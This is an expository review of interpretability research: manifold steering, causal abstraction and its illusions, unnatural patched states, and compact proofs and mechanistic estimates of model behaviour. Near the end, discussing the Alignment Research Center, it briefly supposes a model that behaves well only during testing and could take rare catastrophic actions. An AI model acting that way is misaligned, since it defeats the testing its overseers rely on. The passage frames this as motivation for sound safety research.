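The first measure is ordinary distance, and its shortest paths are straight lines. The second makes movement cheap where natural hidden states are common and expensive where they are rare. If $\rho(h)$ is the density of natural states near $h$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants, it multiplies the square of every small step by

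$$\frac{1}{\alpha\,\rho(h)+\beta}$$

Suppose this factor is 0.01 on the weekday circle and 1 everywhere else. The path from Monday to Thursday along the circle is 10.8 long but has a weighted length of only 1.08, while the straight line is 7.8 long and has a weighted length of nearly 7.8. The third measure is the pullback metric, which defines the length of a step by how much the step changes the output.

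The researchers' main claim is that the second and third measures lead to roughly the same paths, although the second comes from the hidden states and the third from the outputs. They conclude that geometry is "the proper object for enabling principled control". But they didn't compute shortest paths under either measure. They used the spline in place of the shortest path for the second and the reverse search for the third, so their evidence is the $R^2$ values above. Those values support a resemblance between the paths for days, months and letters, and a weak one for ages.

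Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, came closer to using the third measure. They used the same four tasks and the same layer in the instruction-tuned version of the model. They trained a small network to turn hidden states into points whose distances match the Hellinger distances between the outputs. They then looked for the shortest paths under the resulting measure. Their method needs a list of the possible answers, but nobody has to label the prompts or say whether the answers form a loop or a line.

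On weekdays and months, the paths found by Oozeer and colleagues reduced the cumulative distance from natural outputs by factors of 12 and 2.4. On letters and ages, they did worse than the existing methods. A twelvefold improvement on the spline would be surprising if the spline were the model's own route from one day to another. But here too the comparison is uneven, because the new paths replaced all 4,096 numbers in the hidden state, while the spline and the straight line changed only the 64-dimensional part. Oozeer and colleagues warn that this accounts for some of their advantage in reaching the target answer. Their weekday result also rests on only 49 distinct questions, each in 21 wordings.

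### A map learned from the prompt

Days and months have a familiar order in the training text. To test an arrangement that the text couldn't contain, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated nouns, such as "film" and "rain", to the squares of a five-by-five grid and gave the model a sequence of 2,048 nouns from a random walk on the grid. A second version used a cylinder with 81 positions. Hosseini and colleagues used a similar task to study straightening.

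They fitted a curved surface instead of a line, again through averages of the hidden states, and used each noun's true row and column as the surface's coordinates. Distances along this surface had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the matching surface for outputs, on both the grid and the cylinder. For straight-line distances, the correlation was 0.90 on the grid and 0.81 on the cylinder. Moving along one coordinate shifted the model's predictions up or down the grid with little horizontal change, and moving along the other did the reverse. With straight-line steering, the predictions tended to jump from the starting square to the final one, skipping those between.

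This is the strongest part of the study. The model must have built the arrangement from the prompt, so co-occurrence of these nouns in the training text can't explain it. The interventions also show that moving a state on the surface changes the prediction in the expected direction. But the researchers supplied the coordinates, so the study doesn't show that anyone could have found the surface without already knowing the grid.

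The study's other extension, to a network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley, is harder to assess. The correlation was 0.996 when steering along the curves and 0.06 when steering in a straight line. But the researchers computed the "behaviour", a distribution over positions, from the hidden state itself, by measuring its distance from the average state for each position, so a close match between hidden states and behaviour is almost guaranteed. The decoded pictures are more convincing. They show the car moving smoothly up the hill when steering follows the curve, and becoming blurred or ambiguous when it follows the straight line.

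### Steering an estimate

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a quantity that is continuous, unlike the day of the week. They gave Llama 3.2 1B a list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution and looked at its prediction for the next number. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities closely followed the distribution that had generated the list. The researchers therefore treat the mean and standard deviation of the prediction as the model's belief about the source.

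The hidden states for means from 300 to 700, with the standard deviation fixed at 100, lay along a smooth curve. So did the states for standard deviations from 20 to 200, with the mean fixed at 500. The researchers then steered last-layer states from a mean of 300 towards 700. Steering in a straight line raised the predicted mean as intended, but by the time the mean reached 500, the prediction had become much too wide. When they steered along a spline through the averaged states instead, the standard deviation stayed close to 100.

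The reason the straight line fails here is less obvious than it seems. At the final layer, ignoring rescaling, the logits at the midpoint between two hidden states are the average of the logits at each end. The logarithm of a bell curve is a parabola, and the average of two equally wide parabolas centred on 300 and 700 is a parabola of the same width centred on 500. If the model's predictions were exact bell curves of equal width, the straight line would therefore give exactly the right answer halfway along.

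Small departures in the tails are enough to spoil this. Suppose the model gives every number from 0 to 999 at least 0.7% of the probability it gives the most likely number. The predictions at the two ends then have standard deviations of about 111, so they still look like the intended bell curves. But averaging their logits gives a prediction with a standard deviation of about 219, because a number near 300 is very likely under one prediction and, with the 0.7% floor, not unlikely enough under the other to be ruled out. We would need to check Llama's logits in the tails to know whether this happens there, but the example shows that a large side effect of steering can come from parts of the prediction that hardly matter at either end.

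Wide predictions can also occur without steering. Sarfati and colleagues switched the source's mean from 300 to 700 in the middle of a list. The model's mean followed quickly, but its standard deviation first grew and took about 300 tokens to settle. So the model itself passes through wide predictions as it moves from one belief to the other. The spline is the better tool for changing only the mean, but the model doesn't follow that path when the evidence changes.

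The researchers also tried steering with a separate probe for each value of the mean, moving smoothly from one probe to the next. This kept the standard deviation roughly constant only for means between 300 and 500. Adding the curve for the mean to the curve for the standard deviation also failed to predict the hidden states for other combinations of mean and standard deviation.

An independent reproduction found the same curved shapes and the same contrast between steering along the spline and along the straight line. Even with the original code, it did not match the reported figures for how well probes at intermediate means can be interpolated from their neighbours. A reported drop in the number of dimensions at the last layer was also partly due to how the probes were trained, because it disappeared with a different optimiser. Neither problem affects the steering result.

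### What lies between the days

A spline through average hidden states includes states between those averages, whether or not the model uses them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether these in-between states are meaningful for the weekday circle in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. They built the curve as Wurgaft and colleagues did, but mostly at layer 2 and at the weekday token, in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train."

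Moving the layer-2 state around the curve at a constant speed changed the output in steps. The output hardly changed near each day, then changed quickly between days. Earlier work had found similar stable regions between unrelated prompts. Steering at layer 28 gave a much smoother change. Layer 2 also gave steps on the arithmetic questions from the original study, so the choice of sentences doesn't explain the difference.

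Gupta and colleagues then measured sensitivity directly, using the overall size of the Jacobian from layer 2 to layer 28. Sensitivity had seven minima, one at each day. These extended inwards and outwards from the curve like the spokes of a wheel, with more sensitive regions between them. Part of the pattern came from the logits of the weekday names, but a weaker version remained after the researchers removed those tokens from the output.

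Gupta and colleagues next looked for natural inputs, such as the time of day, that would put a hidden state between two days. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* had found that phrases such as "early morning" shift the state towards the previous day. Gupta and colleagues found such shifts too, but for clock times they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", steering halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Steering equally far in the direction that separates late from early times, with its component along the circle removed, changed it by one to two hours.

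The other candidate was uncertainty. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the states stayed close to the spoke for one day or the other and moved 21–27% closer to the centre. A state for an even split might have been halfway between the two days on the circle. A result from the original study, on Llama 3.1 70B, supports this. Adding larger numbers of days made the model less certain of the answer, and the average states for these harder questions formed further circles, stacked into a rough cylinder, rather than filling the gaps in the first circle.

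In ordinary web text, the states for the seven weekdays formed separate clusters once Gupta and colleagues removed the effect of the preceding text. Before that, the states seemed to fill the gaps between days. In the plane of the circle, the states for one weekday were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 apart. Most of this scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together. To remove the shift, Gupta and colleagues swapped each of the other six days into every excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven versions, which reduced the scatter to 0.23.

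How much this counts against a continuous circle depends on the layer. At layer 2, the hidden state at a weekday's token still contains mostly information about that word, and no text contains a word halfway between Monday and Tuesday, so we should expect steps there. The last token of an arithmetic question holds a prediction, which can be spread over several days, so a smooth change there is unsurprising. The uncertainty sentences are a fairer test because the state could have been in a middle position but wasn't. Gupta and colleagues add that low sensitivity has not yet been proven to indicate a natural state, and that a concept with only seven values is especially likely to look discrete.

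The experiments support steering along the curve near the output to get an orderly sequence of answers, but not interpreting a point between two averages as an intermediate day. The curve for numerical estimates is different because a mean of 350 is as meaningful as one of 300 or 400, and the model can be given data that support it.

### Concepts without a known shape

Fitting any of these curves requires knowing the concept's values in advance, and most also require knowing the order of those values. The model's answer is also a single token that names the value. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They list refusal and sycophancy among the cases still to test, where nobody knows what shape to fit and the output shows the concept only indirectly. They also intervened on language models only late in the network, at layer 28 of 32 in the smaller Llama and layer 70 of 80 in the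 larger one.

*PersonaManifold* (2026) applies the idea to personas. For some pairs of personas, the straight path crosses regions that contain no observed personas, and steering there produced incoherent behaviour. A curved path between the same pairs stayed among the observed states. For other pairs, the two paths nearly coincided. The paper uses the ratio of curved to straight distance to predict which pairs need a curved path. On the weekday circle, this ratio is 1.03 for neighbouring days and 1.4 for Monday and Thursday. For small changes, an ordinary steering vector may therefore work almost as well as a curved path, and fitting a curve should help mainly with large ones.

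## When an intervention shows how the model computes

Steering along a curve can move a model's answer from Monday through Tuesday to Wednesday, but this doesn't show that the model counts through the days. To show that it does, we need a hypothesis about the steps of the computation and a way to test each step. Researchers most often propose causal abstraction as the formal standard. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defends it as an account of what it means for a system, such as a brain or a neural network, to carry out a particular computation.

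### An algorithm, a map and a swap

The hypothesis is an algorithm, written as a list of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. Suppose a network adds three digits, $a$, $b$ and $c$. One algorithm first computes $S = a+b$ and then outputs $S+c$. Another first computes $T = b+c$ and then outputs $a+T$. Both always give the right answer, so we can't tell from the network's answers which one it uses. But changing the intermediate variable should have different effects depending on which algorithm the network uses.

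Let the base input be (1, 2, 3) and the source input (4, 5, 1). If we run the first algorithm on the base input but give $S$ the value it has on the source input, which is 9, the output is 9 + 3 = 12. If we do the same with $T$ in the second algorithm, the output is 1 + 6 = 7. An interchange intervention makes the corresponding swap inside the network.

Suppose the network's hidden state is $(a+b+c,\;a+b-c)$ and its output is the first of these numbers. Copying only the first number from the source gives an output of 10, which matches neither algorithm. But half the sum of the two numbers is $S$ and half their difference is $c$, so we can convert the hidden state to these variables, swap $S$ and convert back.

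| Run | Hidden state | $S$ and $c$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | (6, 0) | 3 and 3 | 6 |
| Source input | (10, 8) | 9 and 1 | 10 |
| Base input with $S$ from the source | (12, 6) | 9 and 3 | 12 |

The output is 12, as the first algorithm predicts. The second algorithm fails the test whatever map we use, because the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) produce the same hidden state but have different values of $T$.

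In general, let $\mathcal L$ be the network, $\mathcal H$ the algorithm and $\tau$ the map from the network's states to the algorithm's variables. Each intervention $i$ on the network has a counterpart $\omega(i)$ in the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal L_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(\mathcal H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

for every allowed intervention. In other words, intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as intervening on the algorithm.

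The map for a trained network isn't known in advance, so distributed alignment search (DAS) keeps the network's weights fixed and uses gradient descent to find a rotation of the hidden state for which the swaps give the algorithm's answers. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's top answer matches the algorithm's. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs "true" if both pairs match or both differ. Earlier work found no sets of neurons that represented "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches", but rotating a hidden layer revealed both variables.

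### Any algorithm, if the map is free enough

The definition does not require the map to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any invertible map is allowed, almost any network can be matched with almost any algorithm.

We can see how by making the addition network also store its input. Its hidden state is now $(a+b+c,\;100a+10b+c)$, or (6, 123) for the base input and (10, 451) for the source. The output is still the first number. This network has already added all three digits, yet we can find $T$ in it. The map subtracts the second number's hundreds digit from the first number, which gives 5 for the base and 6 for the source. We swap in the 6 and translate back by adding the base's hundreds digit, 1. The hidden state becomes (7, 123) and the output is 7, which matches the second algorithm. But the map, not the network,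 adds $a$ to $T$. We can find $S$ in the same network by using the units digit instead. We can even find the product $P = ab$, as part of an absurd algorithm that outputs $P + (a+b+c-ab)$.

The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs never produce the same hidden states at any layer. The record ensures this here, while the first addition network violates it.
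- At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The algorithm's variables fit into the network's layers in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof applies the same trick at each layer. Spare coordinates preserve information about the input and earlier swaps, and the map yields a hidden state from which the remaining layers produce the required answer. Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable but note that the third can fail because of the softmax bottleneck.

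In practice, the problem extends to networks that don't solve the task. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs of objects in a small three-layer network. With rotations, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which suggested that the variables were hard to reach there. With a flexible non-linear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. When they gave the network random weights, the most flexible map still reached over 80% accuracy in the best of five runs, although guessing would be right about half the time.

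They found the same with Pythia, a family of open language models, on completing sentences such as "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave the keys to". The algorithm first determines the order of the names and then picks the one that isn't repeated. Flexible maps aligned this algorithm almost perfectly with untrained models of 31 to 410 million parameters, which can't do the task at all.

### What linear maps take for granted

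Linear maps give more plausible results. The largest of these Pythia models began to learn the task around training step 3,000. Accuracy with a linear map roughly followed the model's own progress, while accuracy with an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout training. In the addition network with a record, a linear map can't extract the hundreds digit, so it doesn't find $T$.

But the reason for allowing only linear maps is the belief that models encode their variables linearly, and this is part of what the interventions were supposed to show. If a linear search fails, either the model doesn't use the algorithm or it encodes the variables in another way. Small recurrent networks can learn non-linear codes. Geiger and colleagues know of no such case in a pretrained language model, but the studies they list looked only for linear codes. (The weekday circle doesn't count as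 one, because a linear map can isolate the plane that contains it.)

A linear map can also produce a false match. If the network stored its record as separate numbers, with the hidden state $(a+b+c,\;a,\;b,\;c)$, a linear map would find $T$ by subtracting $a$ from the sum, even though the network still never adds $a$ to $T$. The test's result would therefore depend on how the network stores digits that its output doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues report that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that linear maps too can learn part of the task.

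The non-linear representation dilemma is that simple maps may miss what a model does, flexible maps can fit things it doesn't do, and there is no principled way to choose between them. The same dispute arose over how powerful a probe should be, and control tasks didn't end it.

### Explanations that predict

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm if a map lets us control the network exactly as the algorithm prescribes, however contrived the map. But they deny that every such implementation explains the network's behaviour, because a good explanation should also predict what the network does with new inputs or after further training. If a network compares pairs in the way described above, and has learned to do so with shapes and faces, it should also be able to do so with shapes and arrows once it can tell one arrow from another.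 A contrived map gives us no reason to expect this. As evidence that better maps support such predictions, they cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict how models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as prices in another currency.

One of Sutter and colleagues' own results supports this reply. A flexible map trained on sentences with one set of names had low accuracy on sentences with different names. Their maps did work on new inputs of the kind they were trained on, so an ordinary held-out test set is too easy.

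Under this reply, causal abstraction can still be one part of an explanation, but passing interchange tests is no longer sufficient. The reply also doesn't specify how different the new inputs have to be. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions on maps to vary between systems and tasks, and think some maps may need to follow curved geometry.

### Waking a dormant pathway

Even with the simplest linear map, a swap can have the predicted effect for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output. The hidden state is $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second number plus the third. The first number has no effect on the output, and the second would affect it but is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

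Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5.

| Part copied from the source | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First number | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second number | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Component along (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Swapping either of the first two numbers alone has no effect, but swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0), which combines them, works as well as swapping the third number. The first number differs between the two inputs, and the combined swap adds part of that difference to the second number, which can affect the output.

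Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like the one about Anna and Ben. They measured how much a swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100% removes the preference, and a larger one reverses it. They applied DAS to the hidden layer of a feed-forward update, which earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and to the residual stream just after it, which carries information about the order of the names.

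| Part copied from the source | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8% | 124% |
| Learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| Learned direction without its null-space part | 14% | 128% |

Intervening on a single direction in the feed-forward layer had a large effect, although replacing the whole layer slightly helped the model. Removing the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output eliminated most of this effect. Such a part is easy to find because the layer has 3,072 numbers but adds only 768 to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 independent directions can't affect its output.

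Wu, Geiger and others replied in 2024. According to Sutter and colleagues, they argue that these illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that whether they count as illusions depends on the definition of causality. The small network gives their argument some support. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating its hidden layer makes the diagonal direction play the role of the third number, so calling one real and the other dormant depends on the choice of coordinates. The argument is weaker for GPT-2, where the rotation would have to mix the feed-forward layer with the residual stream.

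Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give a more general account. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source and base states, and $w$ the gradient of the output. For small changes, a swap along a direction $d$ of length 1 changes the output by

$$(w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta)$$

Over a complete set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to $w\cdot\Delta$, the effect of swapping the whole state. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the others together push the output back. The largest effect a single direction can have is

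$$\tfrac12\big(w\cdot\Delta + \|w\|\,\|\Delta\|\big)$$

In the copying network, $\Delta$ is (4, 0, 4) and $w$ is (0, 2, 1). Swapping the whole state raises the output by 4, but swapping only along the best single direction raises it by 8.3, to a value the source input would never produce.

DAS tends to find such directions because its usual training objective rewards larger effects. In a test on film reviews with Qwen2.5-0.5B, intervening along a learned direction in the last layer's hidden state moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed the objective to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared, in this and 13 other models. They recommend comparing every learned direction with a swap of the whole state. Makelov and colleagues present the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 as a success, but even its effect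 is somewhat larger than that of swapping the whole state.

### States the model never produces

Checking whether the patched states could occur naturally would have exposed both false matches. The hidden state (3, 2, 1) can't occur naturally in the copying network, because its second number is always zero. The state (7, 123) can't occur naturally in the addition network either, because the digits 1, 2 and 3 add up to 6. By contrast, the successful swap of $S$ in the first addition network gave (12, 6), which is also the hidden state for the input (4, 5, 3).

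Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) report in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that such states are common. They prove that swapping single coordinates between natural states must sometimes produce unnatural ones, unless the natural states fill a box aligned with the axes. On the weekday circle of radius 4, for example, combining the first coordinate of (4, 0) with the second of (0, 4) gives (4, 4), which lies 5.7 from the centre. They also examined three popular methods: adding an average difference, substituting a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and DAS. All three produced states that differed more from natural states than natural states differed from one another.

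An unnatural state is harmless if later layers respond to it as they would to a natural one. It is misleading if it activates something that natural states don't. Grant and colleagues construct a circuit with three ReLU units that outputs "class A" if any unit is active. Natural A states activate the first or second unit, and natural B states activate none. Adding the average difference between the classes to one of the B states changes the answer from B to A, as intended, but it does so by activating only the third unit, which no natural state activates.

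An intervention can also have side effects that the test doesn't reveal. In an extended version of the circuit with a third answer, C, a signal of 0.8 from the context is enough to produce C after the same intervention, whereas with natural states the signal would have to exceed 1.25. A researcher who tested the intervention only with weaker signals would miss this effect.

One remedy is to add a penalty to DAS that pulls each patched state towards the average of natural states with the intended values. Steering along a curve has a similar aim. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought patched states closer to natural ones without reducing interchange accuracy. In simulated data, alignments that produced less natural states were also less accurate on classes they hadn't been trained on, and the degree of unnaturalness accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy.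 Grant and colleagues caution that smaller departures from natural states make hidden pathways less likely but don't rule them out.

### Does regular geometry produce inference?

In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) intervened differently. Their task uses four made-up words, each with a correct response, "left" or "right". From time to time, all four correct responses reverse without warning. A model that has learned that they reverse together can infer a reversal from one mistake, and then respond correctly to words it hasn't yet seen since the reversal. They count a session as showing inference if the model responds correctly to these words significantly more often than chance.

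The researchers tested 11 Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In sessions with inference, the rule in force had a more consistent direction in the hidden states across words. A decoder trained to identify the rule from two of the words was right 85% of the time on the other two, compared with 75% in sessions without inference. The differences between hidden states under the two rules were also closer to parallel, although their average cosine rose only from 0.41 to 0.50.

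They then retrained the models in two ways. The first was ordinary next-token training on sequences from the task, with different made-up words from those in the test. The second only adjusted the hidden states, without next-token training, so that the differences between rules, between responses and between rewards each pointed in a consistent direction.

| Measure | Original models | Trained on sequences | Trained on geometry |
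|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with inference | 16% | 76% | 43% |
| Accuracy on the first new word after a reversal | 45% | 77% | 63% |

Training the geometry of the lower layers raised accuracy by 5 percentage points, which was not significant. Training the middle layers raised it by 17 points and the upper layers by 21.

Zeng and Wang conclude that this geometry is a mechanism of inference. Their experiments avoid some of the problems with swaps, because the retrained models compute all their own hidden states and no flexible map has to connect those states to an algorithm. But the results don't show that the original models use this geometry to infer reversals. Retraining may have created a pathway that the original models didn't use.

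The sequence training also doesn't establish the direction of cause, because it didn't target the geometry and may have improved the geometry and the inference separately. The geometric training is better evidence because it acts on the geometry directly. But the researchers calculated the directions by grouping hidden states from just before the model answers according to the true rule and the correct response. Making those directions consistent therefore also rewards the model for working out the correct response, so some of the gain may come from the labels rather than the geometry. A control could use the same labels to make the groups easy to separate without making their differences parallel. The stronger effect in the upper layers doesn't resolve this, since information about the correct response may also be more useful near the output.

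An interchange intervention on the original models would be a more direct test. Researchers could copy the component for the current rule from a session under one rule to a session under the other, and check whether the model reverses its responses to all four words. They would also need to compare the effect with that of swapping the whole hidden state, check that the patched states resemble natural ones, and repeat the test with words not used to find the component.

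## Proving bounds on behaviour from a model's internals

Interchange interventions test a causal abstraction only on the inputs that researchers try, while a proof can cover every input in a stated set. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used an account of how small transformers work to prove a lower bound on their accuracy.

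Running a model on every possible input proves its exact accuracy, but this proof is impractically long for most models. A good explanation should let us skip most of this work and still guarantee nearly the same accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations on both accuracy and simplicity. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations a computer needs to check it.

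### The largest of four numbers

The experiment used 151 trained transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and no feed-forward update. Each model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to return the largest. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of all such lists.

The models do this by attending more to larger numbers. Increasing a number by one raises its attention score by about 1.24, almost regardless of which number comes last in the list. After the softmax, a number therefore gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by one. In the list 10, 7, 12, 5, about 92% of the attention goes to 12. The head then copies the numbers it attends to into the output, so 12 gets the highest logit. The order of the list has little effect. The direct path from the last number to the output, which bypasses the head, also has little effect.

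A proof can avoid checking all 16.8 million possible lists because attention takes a weighted average, which can't do more harm than its most harmful term. The model must be right on 10, 7, 12, 5 if it is right on simpler lists that also end in 5, have 12 as their maximum and contain at most one other distinct number, either 10 or 7. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power.

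Some proofs are shorter still because they examine parts of the model separately and assume the worst about each. For instance, they find the most harmful effect that any last number could have through the direct path, and use it for every combination of last number and largest number instead of working out each one. If that effect could change the model's answer for a list, the proof counts the list as an error, even if the model gets it right.

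Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies. The table gives the average guarantee for some of them, with the number of operations rounded to a power of two.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Assume the worst about separate parts | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without separating out averages | 2 million | 34.9% |
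| Summarise attention by its main direction | 4 million | 67.5% |
| The same, with a cheaper limit on the remaining error | 2 million | 31.6% |

Separating out averages doubles the guarantee with almost no extra computation. If two effects both depend on the largest number in the input, taking the worst case of each separately can combine a case where that number is 12 with one where it is 50, though no single input can have both. The proof avoids most of this mismatch by moving the average part of one effect into the calculation for the other.

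The main direction comes from the table of attention scores for every pair of numbers. The table's strongest component is about 620 times as large as the next, so a single ranking of the numbers by size accounts for nearly all of the table. In models where this component was more dominant, proofs of the same length tended to give tighter bounds. This supports the idea that a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound. However, even for the proof strategy with the clearest trend, dominance explained only 41% of the variation between models.

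### How small errors add up

Suppose an explanation predicts that the correct logit leads every other logit by at least $m$, and that the unexplained part of the model can shift any logit by at most $e$. In the worst case, the correct logit falls by $e$ and a rival's rises by $e$, so the answer is safe if

$$m > 2e$$

In the weekday example, Friday has a logit of 4 and the next-highest logits are 2.5. The lead is 1.5, so Friday is certain to keep the highest logit if $e$ is below 0.75. If $e$ were 1, Friday's logit could fall to 3 while Thursday's rose to 3.5. The model might still answer correctly, but the proof couldn't guarantee it. The share of inputs that pass this test is a lower bound on the model's accuracy.

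With several layers, later layers can amplify the errors of earlier ones. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) writes the limit on the total error after layer $\ell$ as

$$\varepsilon_\ell = K\varepsilon_{\ell-1} + \delta_\ell$$

Here $\delta_\ell$ is the largest new error at that layer, and $K$ is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the difference between two hidden states. The weekday unembeddings have length 1, so an error of length $\varepsilon$ in the final hidden state shifts any weekday's logit by at most $\varepsilon$. Suppose every layer adds an error of 0.1.

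| Layers | Worst case, $K=1$ | Worst case, $K=2$ | Typical size if errors point in random directions, $K=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 25.5 | 0.28 |
| 32 | 3.2 | 430 million | 0.57 |

The guarantee fails at the eighth layer if layers don't amplify errors, and at the fourth if each layer can double them. But errors in random directions would mostly cancel, and their combined size would typically be below the limit of 0.75 even after 32 layers.

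Gross and colleagues ran into this problem within a single layer, because the attention scores depend on a product of four matrices. They removed the strongest components of each matrix, and what remained looked like noise. In one model, they multiplied out the remainders and found that the noise changed the difference between two scores by at most 1.85. On the same scale, raising a number by one adds about 7 to its score, so the noise is almost harmless.

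A short proof has to avoid multiplying the matrices. If it multiplies limits on their sizes instead, the limit on the noise becomes 43 or 2,732, depending on how it measures size. With a limit of 43, the proof can't rule out that a number gets less attention than a number six lower. With a limit of 2,732, it can't rule out anything, because the numbers span only 63 steps. A more careful method reduced the limit to 5.67, but it still had to multiply some of the matrices. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why noise doesn't build up in a network. If they're right, better interpretability wouldn't remove the problem.

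### Proofs for other models

Researchers had to write these proofs by hand for every model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* proposes generating them from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that uses one list of features to reconstruct the hidden states at many layers. The paper also cites earlier work on networks that learned group operations, which are rules for combining things such as rotations. In that work, a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length.

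The test model had 33 million parameters and wrote simple children's stories. The errors were so large that the bound for the whole model guaranteed nothing, though the bound within a single feed-forward layer was still informative. Much of the error came from features that acted on the same neuron, because a proof that checks features one at a time misses their combined effect. On average, the strongest feature supplied only 30% of a neuron's total input from features. A training penalty on the other features raised this share to 80%, while the crosscoder's reconstruction error rose by 20%.

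Another approach is to guarantee less. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove statements that hold for all small changes to one input, within a set limit. They can certify, for example, that the same positions keep receiving the most attention. This makes a finding about that input more reliable, but the proof doesn't cover inputs outside the limit. The attention result also doesn't guarantee the model's answer, which depends on more than the attention pattern.

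### Estimating without a proof

If worst-case bounds are too pessimistic, we can try to estimate a model's average behaviour instead. The Alignment Research Center wants to do this from the model's internals. It is most interested in the probability of a catastrophic action, which may be too rare to show up in any test. The Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the model's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, while estimating the combined probability directly would take about $10^{18}$.

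The organisation calls such an estimate mechanistic if it never assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a rough analysis predicts an average output of 0, but the model outputs 1 on all of the 100 inputs we try. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. If there are $2^n$ possible inputs, a mechanistic estimate is only $100/2^n$ until someone finds a structural reason for the model to output 1 on the other inputs too. Refusing to generalise from the tested inputs makes more sense for a model that might behave well only during testing than for an ordinary program, where it seems perverse.

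The organisation conjectures that, given a suitable explanation of the network, mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computation. It calls this the matching sampling principle. The explanation can be as long as the list of weights, and people need not be able to understand it, because only an algorithm has to use it. Unlike a compact proof, the estimate comes with no guarantee for the particular model. If the three conditions in the example were not independent, the estimate could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

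The main result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons, which are stacks of feed-forward layers without attention. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a network with random weights when its inputs follow a bell curve, without running any inputs through it. For each layer, their algorithm calculates the average activity of the neurons, how the activities vary together and, in more detailed versions, how far their distribution departs from a bell curve. It calculates these quantities, called cumulants, from those of the layer before.

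For a single ReLU neuron whose input is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the average output is exactly $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40. An estimate from 100 samples would typically be off by 0.06. Such formulas are approximate in a deep network, but they become more accurate as the layers get wider.

In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four, using the same amount of computation. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues also prove that, at a fixed depth and for high enough accuracy, their method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the width. The theorem covers polynomial activation functions and holds on average over random weights, not for every individual network.

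The method did especially well on rare events. Its typical error was below 30% for events with a probability of about two in a million, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples require. That many samples would usually include no such event.

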